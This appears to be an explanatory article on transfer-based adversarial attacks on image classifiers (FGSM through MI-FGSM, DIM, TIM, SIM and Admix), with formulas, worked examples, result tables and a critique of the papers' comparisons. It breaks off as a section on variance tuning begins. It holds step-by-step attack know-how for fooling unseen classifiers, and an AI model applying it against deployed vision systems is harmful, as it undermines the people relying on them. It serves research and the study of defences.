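# Admix, variance tuning and gradient averaging: how altered copies of an image make adversarial perturbations transfer between models

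## What is a transferable adversarial example, and how is one made?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-studied target is the image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a probability for each class, such as "washer" or "walking stick". The altered photograph looks like the original to a person, perhaps with some faint noise, but the classifier labels it as something else, often with high confidence.

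Some adversarial examples also fool classifiers that the attacker has never had access to. This is called transfer, and it makes adversarial examples a security problem even for systems whose internals are secret. Transfer is unreliable, however. An attack can succeed on every image against the network used to compute the perturbations, but on only a fifth of the images against a similar network. Admix, variance tuning and gradient averaging are related ways of raising that share. They all change only the gradient used in a simple attack, so this section explains the simple attack first.

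### Loss, gradient and budget

An image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, with 268,203 of them in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. The loss $J(x,y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x$, whose true class is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. An attacker raises the loss by changing the image and leaves the parameters fixed.

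The attacker uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, to decide how to adjust the image. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, can also compute this gradient in a single pass, but it requires access to the whole network, including its parameters.

The attacker tries to maximise $J(x^{adv},y)$ while keeping the largest change to any pixel value, written $\lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty$, within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Most work on transfer sets $\epsilon$ to 16, about 6% of the full range of pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 because people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they notice it at all. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel may change by up to 16 at once.

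An attacker who cannot see inside the target, called the victim model, computes the gradient on another network, the surrogate model, and then tries the finished image on the victim. Papers call the attack on the surrogate "white-box" and the attack on the victim "black-box". *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, defines the attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. The experiments mostly use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Any wrong class counts as a misclassification, even if the model only confuses two breeds of sled dog.

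### One step, then many

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero), so every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the gradient stayed constant over that distance, no other move within the budget would raise the loss more.

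In an image of two pixels, with values 100 and 150, the gradient of the loss might be (0.03, −0.01). Brightening the first pixel then raises the loss, and so does darkening the second. With a limit of 16 per pixel, FGSM returns (116, 134). If the gradient stayed constant, the loss would rise by 16 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.64. The first pixel affects the loss three times as much as the second, but FGSM changes both by the same amount because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

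Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because images have so many pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each one stays tiny. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They explain transfer by arguing that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and so share many harmful directions. To test this, they made adversarial examples of handwritten digits on a deep network and gave them to a much simpler, nearly linear classifier. The two models chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. For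 a markedly non-linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

The gradient of a real network does not stay constant over 16 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the signed step with a small step size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the iterative method, I-FGSM:

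$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\},\qquad x_0 = x.$$

Clipping moves any pixel value outside the budget or the range from 0 to 255 back to the nearest allowed value. Later papers usually set the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so a budget of 16 over ten steps gives a step size of 1.6. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out, the steps then cannot add up to more than the budget, so clipping to the budget is unnecessary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common variant, starts from a random point near the image and does not tie the step size to the budget, so it has to clip.

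In the two-pixel image, the first small step leads to (101.6, 148.4). If the gradient there is (−0.002, −0.006), the second step leads to (100.0, 146.8), which returns the first pixel to its original value.

Several small steps fool the surrogate far more often than one large step, but the resulting examples transfer less well. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked Google's image classifier Inception-v3 and succeeded on 72.3% of images with FGSM and on all of them with I-FGSM. The order reversed when they tried the same altered images on its successor, Inception-v4, where FGSM succeeded on 28.2% and I-FGSM on 22.8%. I-FGSM's examples transferred less as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Newer networks show the same reversal. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, the 2026 benchmark reports 32.8% for the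 single step and 17.7% for ten small ones.

Dong and colleagues explain this as fitting the surrogate too closely. Two networks trained on the same task learn similar class boundaries around a given photograph, but the boundaries differ in fine detail, leaving small regions where one network errs and the other does not. Because I-FGSM always takes the locally steepest signed step, it easily ends in such a region, at a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss, where the perturbation does not fool the victim. FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss that is wrong over the full distance, so it often fails even on the surrogate, but it cannot follow the surrogate's fine detail.

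### Momentum and look-ahead

Their remedy comes from the training of networks. Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sum, so that one odd gradient cannot turn the path around. The resulting attack, MI-FGSM, is the base on which Admix and variance tuning build:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

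starting from $g_0 = 0$. The divisor is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past survives each step. At $\mu = 1$ all past gradients count equally, and Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked at about that value.

In the two-pixel image, the first gradient has an L1 norm of 0.04, so it enters the sum as (0.75, −0.25). The second has a norm of 0.008 and enters as (−0.25, −0.75). The sum is (0.5, −1.0), so the second step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, giving (103.2, 146.8). The first pixel keeps moving up even though its latest gradient is negative. Dividing by the norm matters because gradients vary considerably in size from step to step. Without it, the second gradient here would have counted for only a fifth as much as the first.

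With momentum, transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time. Dong and colleagues also measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that momentum kept them better aligned, which fits the idea of a path that passes over small pockets. They mention that transfer may also improve because a steadier path produces a larger overall perturbation within the same limit per pixel. In the example, I-FGSM has moved the image by (0, −3.2) after two steps, and MI-FGSM by (3.2, −3.2). The paper's measurements do not separate the two effects.

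Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, added a look-ahead, also from optimisation theory. Their NI-FGSM differs from MI-FGSM only in taking the gradient at $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$, a point further along the accumulated direction, instead of at $x_t$. After one step in the example, that point is (102.8, 148.0) instead of (101.6, 148.4). If the loss surface bends ahead, the gradient from the further point corrects the path early.

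The size of $g_t$ doesn't matter in MI-FGSM, because only its sign affects the image, but in NI-FGSM it sets the length of the look-ahead. This difference is easy to miss when implementing the formula. Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm, a sum over 268,203 values, makes a typical entry so small that, over ten steps, the look-ahead shifts an average pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a grey level. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead makes the look-ahead comparable in size to an ordinary step.

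Wang and He (2021) tested the look-ahead in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*. For adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, it raised the success rate from 43.6% to 51.7%. Against a model trained to resist adversarial examples, the rate rose only from 13.1% to 13.5%. They also note that NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM both become I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$, and that I-FGSM becomes FGSM when $T = 1$.

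### The analogy with training a network

Momentum and look-ahead were both borrowed from network training, and the analogy behind them has guided most of the later work. Dong and colleagues sketched the analogy in 2017, and Lin and colleagues spelled it out. Engineers training a network adjust its parameters to do well on training data and hope that it will generalise, that is, do well on new data. An attacker making an adversarial example adjusts the perturbed image instead of the parameters. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the victims to the test data, and transfer to generalisation. An adversarial example that fools only its surrogate is therefore like a network that has memorised its training set.

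On this view, a better optimiser and more data, the two common ways to improve generalisation, also improve transfer. Momentum and look-ahead improve the optimiser. Adding surrogates corresponds to adding data, and experiments directly support this part of the analogy. Using MI-FGSM with a single surrogate, Dong and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 on 53.6% to 69.8% of images, depending on which of three other networks they used. When they attacked all three together, by averaging the outputs that feed into the probabilities, they fooled it on 87.9%.

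But training good surrogates takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues proposed a substitute called model augmentation, named after data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with cropped, flipped or resized copies of its images. If a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ of the image hardly changes the loss, so that $J(\mathcal{T}(x),y)\approx J(x,y)$, then applying it before the network $f$ gives $f'(x) = f(\mathcal{T}(x))$, in effect a new network that classifies about as well. An attacker can make several such networks from one surrogate without further training. The definition doesn't guarantee that they differ much from one another or resemble a victim. The method rests on an analogy in which surrogates play the part of training data, so a single surrogate amounts to a training set of one item. The analogy suggests the method but doesn't establish why it works.

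### Altering the image before taking the gradient

By 2019, three input transformations were well known. Each alters a single image, and the attack uses the altered version only to compute the gradient, then adds the perturbation to the original image.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the diverse input method (DIM) in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability 0.5, they enlarge the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330, place it at a random position in a 330-by-330 frame, and fill the margin with zeros; otherwise they use the image unaltered. Defenders had found that simple transformations like these often stop an adversarial example from working, which partly inspired the method. A perturbation computed through such transformations should survive more of them.

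DIM uses one randomly altered copy of the image per step instead of averaging over several, so it needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM. On 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 15, it raised the success rate of attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Momentum alone reached 36.6% and the two together reached 63.9%, so they seem to address partly different problems. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations lose their advantage when the surrogate itself resists adversarial examples, and that resizing causes most of the harm.

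The translation-invariant method, TIM, shifts the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, set out to maximise a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies,

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x),y),$$

where $T_{ij}$ moves the picture by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other. With shifts of up to 10 pixels either way this requires 441 gradients per step. They found a shortcut that requires one. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted copy is the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same amount. If the gradient at the shifted picture is nearly equal to the gradient at the original, then the whole sum reduces to one gradient, moved about in all directions and averaged. That operation is a convolution, $W * \nabla_x J(x,y)$, where the kernel $W$ is a small grid of weights.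 Put simply, TIM blurs the gradient before taking its sign.

The evidence for the shortcut is weaker than it looks. The 2019 experiments showed that the average loss hardly changes for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but two pictures can have the same loss and quite different gradients. In fact, if shifting a picture never changed the loss, the gradient would shift with the picture. Moving it back would restore the original gradient, so averaging would produce no blur. The case for the blur therefore rests on its results, which are good when the victim has a defence. Adding it to DIM raised the success rate against one adversarially trained network from 24.2% to 46.9%. The 2019 paper attributes this to defended networks relying on different regions of the picture, so that a perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate's regions transfers poorly to them.

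Lin and colleagues contributed the scale-invariant method, SIM. "Scale" here refers to brightness, not size. SIM divides all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the gradients over the five copies:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_x J(x/2^i,\,y),\qquad m = 5.$$

Of the three methods, only SIM uses gradient averaging, which means computing several gradients in every step and using their mean. To justify the copies, Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the average loss was stable between 0.1 and 1.3. They did not know why, but suggested batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales signals inside the network, as a possible cause. SIM's darkest copy is scaled by 1/16 (0.0625), below the range they tested.

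### The test of 2021

The papers that introduced Admix and variance tuning both appeared in 2021, came from overlapping groups, and use almost the same test. The test uses 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, spread over the 1,000 classes. The perturbation budget is 16, with ten steps of 1.6 and a decay factor of 1.0. An earlier paper by Lin and colleagues lists 16 steps of 1.6, which contradicts its own rule for the step size.

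Four of the seven networks had ordinary training, and each serves in turn as the surrogate: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101. The other three, two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, are adversarially trained and serve only as victims. They come from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Earlier adversarial training had used examples computed with a single step on the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained this way learns to make its own gradient misleading. A one-step attack computed on one such network fooled it on 26.6% of images, while an attack computed on an undefended Inception-v4 fooled it on 36.3%. They therefore added examples computed on other, fixed networks as well. This means the three victims were trained against perturbations computed on other networks, which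 is the kind of attack the test measures.

Wang, He and colleagues (*Admix*, 2021) and Wang and He report these success rates (%) with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. DIM, TIM and SIM all run on top of MI-FGSM.

| Network tested | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | DIM | TIM | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 43.6 | 51.7 | 64.3 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
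| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.4 | 50.3 | 60.9 | 43.6 | 67.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 53.2 | 39.5 | 62.7 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, first | 13.1 | 13.5 | 19.9 | 24.8 | 32.5 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, second | 12.8 | 13.2 | 18.3 | 21.3 | 30.7 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 17.3 |

Both new methods build on MI-FGSM. In the table's MI-FGSM column, the attack fools its surrogate on every image, Inception-v4 on 43.6% of images, and the first adversarially trained network on 13.1%. Admix and variance tuning try to bring the rates on other models closer to the surrogate's. Admix mixes in faint images of other classes, and variance tuning samples gradients around the current image.

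SIM has the highest success rate against every victim, but it computes five gradients per step while the other attacks compute one, so the table does not compare the methods at equal compute. The choice of victims is also narrow. Two of the three ordinary victims belong to the same Inception family as the surrogate, and the attacks succeed least often against the third, ResNet-101.

Comparisons between papers need more caution than comparisons within the table. For MI-FGSM from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, Dong and colleagues reported a success rate of 48.8% in 2017. They used the same budget, number of steps and decay factor, but chose their own 1,000 images. Xie and colleagues reported 36.6%, with a slightly smaller budget and smaller steps. With 1,000 images, chance alone can shift the success rate by about three percentage points either way.

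## How does Admix use images from other classes?

DIM, TIM and SIM each alter one image at a time. Wang and colleagues, who presented Admix at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021, asked whether other images could also help. They drew on the analogy with training, by which an attacker can try any technique that engineers use to enlarge a training set. One popular such technique, mixup, blends pairs of images.

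### Why mixup fails as an attack

Mixup takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and trains the network on a weighted average of both the images and the labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a blend of a washer and a walking stick gets the label "70% washer, 30% walking stick". Networks trained on such blends tend to do better on new images.

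Mixup becomes an attack if $x_i$ is the image under attack, $x_j$ is a random other image, and the gradient is taken at their blend. Wang and colleagues added this to MI-FGSM, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. In the published version of their paper, success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, while transfer improved only slightly. An earlier version instead reports that success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 77.2% and that transfer also got worse, falling from 43.6% to 33.7% against Inception-v4 and from 13.1% to 10.2% against the first adversarially trained network.

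Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that mixup treats both images alike, so the other image can dominate the one under attack. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the blend is 90% walking stick, so its gradient mostly shows how to disrupt the classification of a walking stick and may be a poor guide to changing the washer.

The other reason is the blended label. With cross-entropy, the loss for a blended label is the same blend of two losses:

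$$J(\tilde x,\tilde y) = \lambda J(\tilde x,y_i) + (1-\lambda)J(\tilde x,y_j).$$

An attacker who increases this loss pushes the image away from both "washer" and "walking stick". But the attack would succeed if the model classified the washer as a walking stick, so the second term's contribution to each step makes one successful outcome less likely.

### A faint second image and an unchanged label

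Admix changes both things. It keeps the image under attack dominant, adds only a faint copy of the other image, and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde x = \gamma\,(x + \eta\, x').$$

Here $x'$ is the add-in image from another class, $\eta$ is its strength, and $\gamma$ is a scale factor between 0 and 1 that darkens the whole mixture. Wang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.2 and use SIM's five scales, from 1 down to 1/16.

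If a pixel has the value 100 and the add-in image has the value 200 in the same place, the mixture is 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140. The five scales turn this into 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75. For the two-pixel image used earlier, (100, 150), an add-in of (200, 50) gives (140, 160), then (70, 80), (35, 40) and so on.

Since pixel values are never negative, the add-in can only brighten the picture before scaling darkens it. A pixel of 240 would come out at 280, above the normal maximum, and the formula does not bring it back into range. Mixup cannot exceed the maximum, because its two weights sum to 1, which keeps the blend between the two originals. Mixup picks a point on the straight line between $x$ and $x'$, whereas Admix, in its general form, picks a point in a triangle whose corners are a black image, $x$, and the sum $x + x'$. Wang and colleagues say this extra freedom makes the copies more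 varied. In the settings they use, however, $\eta$ is fixed, so the five copies for each add-in lie on a single line from black to $x + 0.2x'$.

The added image can shift a pixel of the copy by up to 51 grey levels, about three times the usual perturbation budget of 16. But the attack discards the copy after taking its gradient, so the added image never enters the finished adversarial example.

### The algorithm

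The averaged gradient for one step is

$$\bar g_{t+1} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\nabla_{x_t} J\left(\frac{x_t+\eta\,x'_k}{2^i},\,y\right),$$

where $x'_1$, $x'_2$ and $x'_3$ are three add-in images and $i$ runs through the five scales. Admix puts this in place of the single gradient in MI-FGSM, so the whole attack runs as follows.

1. Start from the unaltered image, with the same budget, step size and decay factor as MI-FGSM.
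2. Draw three images at random from other classes.
3. Add each of them to the current image $x_t$ at strength 0.2, and darken each mixture to the five scales. This makes fifteen copies.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for each copy, always with the true label $y$ of the image under attack, and average the fifteen gradients.
5. Divide the average by its L1 norm, add it to the running sum, and take a signed step along the sum, as in MI-FGSM.
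6. Go back to the draw in line 2, and stop after ten steps.

Admix draws new add-in images at each iteration, so one attack uses up to thirty different ones. It also computes 150 gradients, compared with 50 for SIM and 10 for plain MI-FGSM.

The fifteen gradients do not count equally, although the formula looks like a plain average. The attacker wants to know how the loss changes with the pixels of $x$, but the network receives the copy $z = \gamma(x+\eta x')$. Raising a pixel of $x$ by one grey level raises the same pixel of $z$ by only $\gamma$. By the chain rule,

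$$\nabla_x J(z,y) = \gamma\,\nabla_z J(z,y).$$

The gradient at the darkest copy is scaled to one sixteenth of its size in the average. If the gradients at the five copies were equally large, the brightest would contribute about 52% of the total and the darkest about 3%. The add-in image does not depend on $x$, so it adds no term to the derivative. It affects the result only by changing the point at which the attack takes the gradient.

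The factor is easy to omit in code that takes gradients at the copies and then averages them, and omitting it can reverse the change to a pixel. Suppose the gradient is (0.02, −0.02) at the copy (140, 160) and (0.01, 0.03) at the copy (70, 80). With the second gradient halved, the sum is (0.025, −0.005), so the attack darkens the second pixel. Without the halving, the sum is (0.03, 0.01), so the attack brightens that pixel. Omitting the constant 1/15 makes no difference, because line 5 divides by the norm.

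In a real network, the gradients at the darker copies are probably not the same size as at the bright one. If a network ignored brightness completely, so that $J(\gamma z,y) = J(z,y)$ for every scale, differentiating both sides would give $\gamma\nabla J(\gamma z,y) = \nabla J(z,y)$. The gradient at a dark copy would be larger by a factor of $1/\gamma$, which would exactly cancel the factor $\gamma$ from the chain rule. All five copies would then contribute the same gradient, and four of them would be redundant. The scales can therefore help only to the extent that the network's response changes with brightness, even though the method is called "scale-invariant".

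When $\eta = 0$, the add-in images drop out of the formula. The sum then repeats the same five gradients three times, and dividing by 15 gives the average that SIM uses. SIM is therefore a special case of Admix, so combining the two makes no sense, though Admix can be combined with DIM and TIM. SIM is also the natural baseline, because the two methods differ only in the add-in images and the extra gradients they require.

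### The results of 2021

These success rates (%) are Admix's original results, not a current ranking, since Wang and colleagues returned to the method in their 2026 benchmark. They come from the test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and seven networks, and cover SIM and Admix, alone and in combination, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. All six attacks run on top of MI-FGSM.

| Network tested | SIM | SIM + DIM | SIM + DIM + TIM | Admix | Admix + DIM | Admix + DIM + TIM |
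|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 69.4 | 85.0 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 67.3 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, first | 32.5 | 48.0 | 65.2 | 39.0 | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, second | 30.7 | 45.1 | 63.3 | 39.2 | 49.9 | 71.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.3 | 24.9 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 52.4 |

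Against Inception-v4, Admix alone succeeds on 82.6% of images, compared with 69.4% for SIM. Both fool the surrogate every time. Admix's gains over SIM are smaller against adversarially trained networks, and the gain against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, from 17.3% to 19.2%, is small enough to be chance. In their running text, Wang and colleagues give SIM's rate against the first adversarially trained network as 30.7%, but that is its rate against the second. Using it would overstate Admix's gain against the first network as 8.3 points instead of 6.5.

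The pattern holds for the other three surrogates, but the gain on ordinary victims varies. Averaged over the three ordinary victims, Admix beats SIM by 13.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 10.9 with ResNet-101, 8.5 with Inception-v4 and 5.7 with Inception-ResNet-v2. SIM's own success rate rises in that order, so Admix adds less when SIM already does better. Against the adversarially trained networks, the average gain is between 5.6 and 7.8 points for every surrogate.

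When both are combined with DIM and TIM, Admix's success rate is 5.4 to 7.8 percentage points higher than SIM's. But most of the success against adversarially trained networks comes from the other methods in the combination. Adding TIM's blur to Admix and DIM raises the success rate against the first of these networks from 52.2% to 72.2%, a far larger gain than replacing SIM with Admix gives against any network in the same comparison. The blur slightly lowers the success rate against ordinary networks.

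Wang and colleagues then computed perturbations on all four ordinary networks together. The rates against the three adversarially trained networks rose to 93.9%, 92.3% and 90.0% for Admix with DIM and TIM, and to 91.1%, 90.3% and 86.8% for SIM with DIM and TIM. They tried the same examples on nine further defences. These included the three best entries in a 2017 competition, several filters that clean up the image before classification (JPEG compression is one), and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The Admix combination averaged 83.3% and the SIM combination 79.9%. (The nine entries for Admix in fact average 83.4%.)

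The Admix paper notes that Admix's margin over SIM tends to grow with the strength of the defence, but the share of SIM's failures that it removes shrinks. Against JPEG compression, SIM's combination already succeeds on 93.2% of images, which leaves little room for improvement, so the 2.2 points that Admix adds remove about a third of the remaining failures. Against randomised smoothing, SIM's combination reaches 69.2%, and Admix adds 5.7 points but removes under a fifth of the failures. Against an adversarially trained version of smoothing, the strongest of the nine defences, it removes only about a tenth. These results give little evidence that Admix has a special advantage against strong defences.

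### Taking the method apart

Wang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They plotted the results without printing the values, so only the direction of each effect is certain.

The Admix paper varied the number of add-in images, starting from zero, which it treats as SIM. Transfer to all six victim models improved as the number rose to three. Beyond three, transfer tended to fall against ordinary networks but kept improving against adversarially trained ones. The paper uses three as a compromise between attack success and computation.

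To test the strength $\eta$, they held the number of add-ins at three. Transfer was lowest at a strength of zero and rose quickly. It peaked at 0.2 for Admix alone against the adversarially trained networks, and at 0.2 or 0.25 for the combination with DIM and TIM against all victims. The attack fooled the surrogate on at least 99.7% of images at every strength they tried, so an add-in that is too strong evidently hurts transfer well before it hurts the attack on the surrogate.

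Wang and colleagues chose both settings using results from the same six victim models on which they report success, which an attacker without access to those models could not do. This slightly inflates the reported success rates, but it probably matters little for the comparison with SIM, since Admix was ahead across a range of settings.

Wang and colleagues also ran mixup without blending the labels, and Admix with blended labels, and compared them with the standard forms. Both methods did better with the original label than with blended labels. This supports label blending as one reason for mixup's failure, because nothing else changes between the two versions of each method. Admix with blended labels still beat both forms of mixup, which they take as evidence for the other reason, that the image under attack must dominate. But Admix also uses darkened copies, and mixup as defined does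 not, so some of the difference may come from these copies, which SIM had already shown to be useful on their own.

The last comparison is with CutMix, another network-training technique, which cuts a rectangular patch out of one image and pastes in a patch from another. Wang and colleagues tested it with the same procedure as Admix. Its perturbations transferred better than SIM's to ordinary networks but worse to adversarially trained ones, and Admix did better than both in every case. They conclude that content from other classes does not always help, and they read the result as support for their hypothesis that faintly adding another image moves the copy closer to a decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer changes.

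CutMix may be weaker for a simpler reason. Where the patch covers a pixel of the image under attack, changing that pixel has no effect on the copy, so by the chain rule the gradient there is exactly zero. If the patch happens to cover the washer, the remaining gradient is mostly over the background. An Admix copy, by contrast, has a usable gradient at every pixel. The two methods therefore differ in their gradients as well as in their distance from a boundary, and the experiment does not show which difference matters.

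None of these experiments tests whether the added image has to come from another class, because Wang and colleagues did not try a second photograph of the same class or a meaningless pattern of the same strength. With 1,000 classes, a photograph drawn at random would nearly always belong to another class anyway, so the rule is easy to follow. But the explanation that Admix works by using "information from other categories" assumes that the added image's class matters, which was not tested. The results fit equally well with the view that any large, varied, picture-like disturbance would work.

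### Three times the gradients

The 2021 comparison between Admix and SIM is uneven because Admix computes fifteen gradients per step and SIM five, and averaging over more copies might help whatever the copies contain. The ablation on add-in images partly addresses this. Transfer rose against every victim model as the number of add-ins went from zero to three, so one add-in beat none, even though Admix with one add-in computes only five gradients, the same as SIM. The faint second image therefore contributes something beyond the extra computation, at least when the perturbations are crafted on Inception-v3. The paper does not report how much of Admix's 13.2-point lead against Inception-v4 would remain with equal computation.

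In the printed results, SIM with DIM usually beats Admix alone with a third of the gradients. It needs only five per step, because DIM just resizes each copy at random before the network processes it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SIM with DIM has the higher success rate against all six victims, including 85.0% to 82.6% against Inception-v4 and 48.0% to 39.0% against the first adversarially trained network. Across all four surrogates, it does better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. An attacker who already had SIM in 2021 would have gained more from random resizing, which adds almost no computation, than from adding other images, which triples the number of gradients. Admix with DIM does better than either attack, but it also needs three times as many gradients as SIM with DIM.

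*Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) gives more direct measurements. A targeted attack must make the victim give one particular wrong answer, which is much harder than causing just any error. All the attacks in this comparison include a variant of DIM's random resizing. The success rates (%) are averages over ten networks, which include the surrogate itself in the first three columns. The times are for attacks that use the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

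| Attack | Gradients per step | Seconds per image | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 | From Inception-v3 | From adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 1 | 3.29 | 49.4 | 35.8 | 14.2 | 64.7 |
| Admix, one scale | 3 | 9.73 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 18.2 | 68.2 |
| SIM | 5 | 16.16 | 62.8 | 42.0 | 16.8 | 66.0 |
| Admix, five scales | 15 | 49.19 | 67.2 | 47.8 | 19.1 | 66.0 |

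The time per image is almost exactly proportional to the number of gradients, so full Admix takes three times as long as SIM. It gains 4.4 points over SIM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 5.8 with DenseNet-121, 2.3 with Inception-v3 and none with the adversarially trained model.

The row for Admix with one scale removes the darkened copies and leaves only the add-in images. With three gradients to SIM's five, it beats SIM from three of the four surrogates. This is better evidence for the add-in images than anything in the 2021 results, because here Admix uses less computation than SIM. But against a separate group of six networks, five of them vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), SIM beats one-scale Admix by 22.0% to 15.9% from ResNet-50 and by 49.7% to 43.5% from the adversarially trained surrogate. The darkened copies seem to matter more for attacking networks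 with a different architecture from the surrogate's.

Computation can also be equalised by allowing every method just one altered copy per step, as *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) does. It starts from an attack that already combines random resizing, TIM, added noise, random removal of patches of the perturbation and a form of look-ahead. Adding SIM's scaling brings the average success rate to 43.12%, and adding Admix, which includes the scaling, brings it to 44.11%. The gain of about one percentage point is small, but this is a hard test for Admix because the attack already varies each copy in four other ways.

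The comparison with DIM alone was even more unequal, because Admix averaged over fifteen copies per step and DIM used one. In 2021 Admix reached 82.6% against Inception-v4 and DIM reached 64.3%. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise the papers on Admix, SIM and variance tuning for such unequal comparisons. When they gave every input transformation the same number of copies, DIM, the oldest, outperformed all the others, including Admix.

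## How does variance tuning use the gradients around an image?

Variance tuning takes gradients at copies of the image with random noise added, and uses their average to correct the gradient at the image itself. Admix's copies have another photograph faintly added instead of noise. Wang and He presented variance tuning at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in 2021. They noticed that MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM use gradients only from points along the attack's path, and expected that gradients from around those points would help the attack avoid fitting the surrogate too closely. The name and part of the reasoning come from variance reduction, a family of techniques for training models faster.

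### Variance reduction in training

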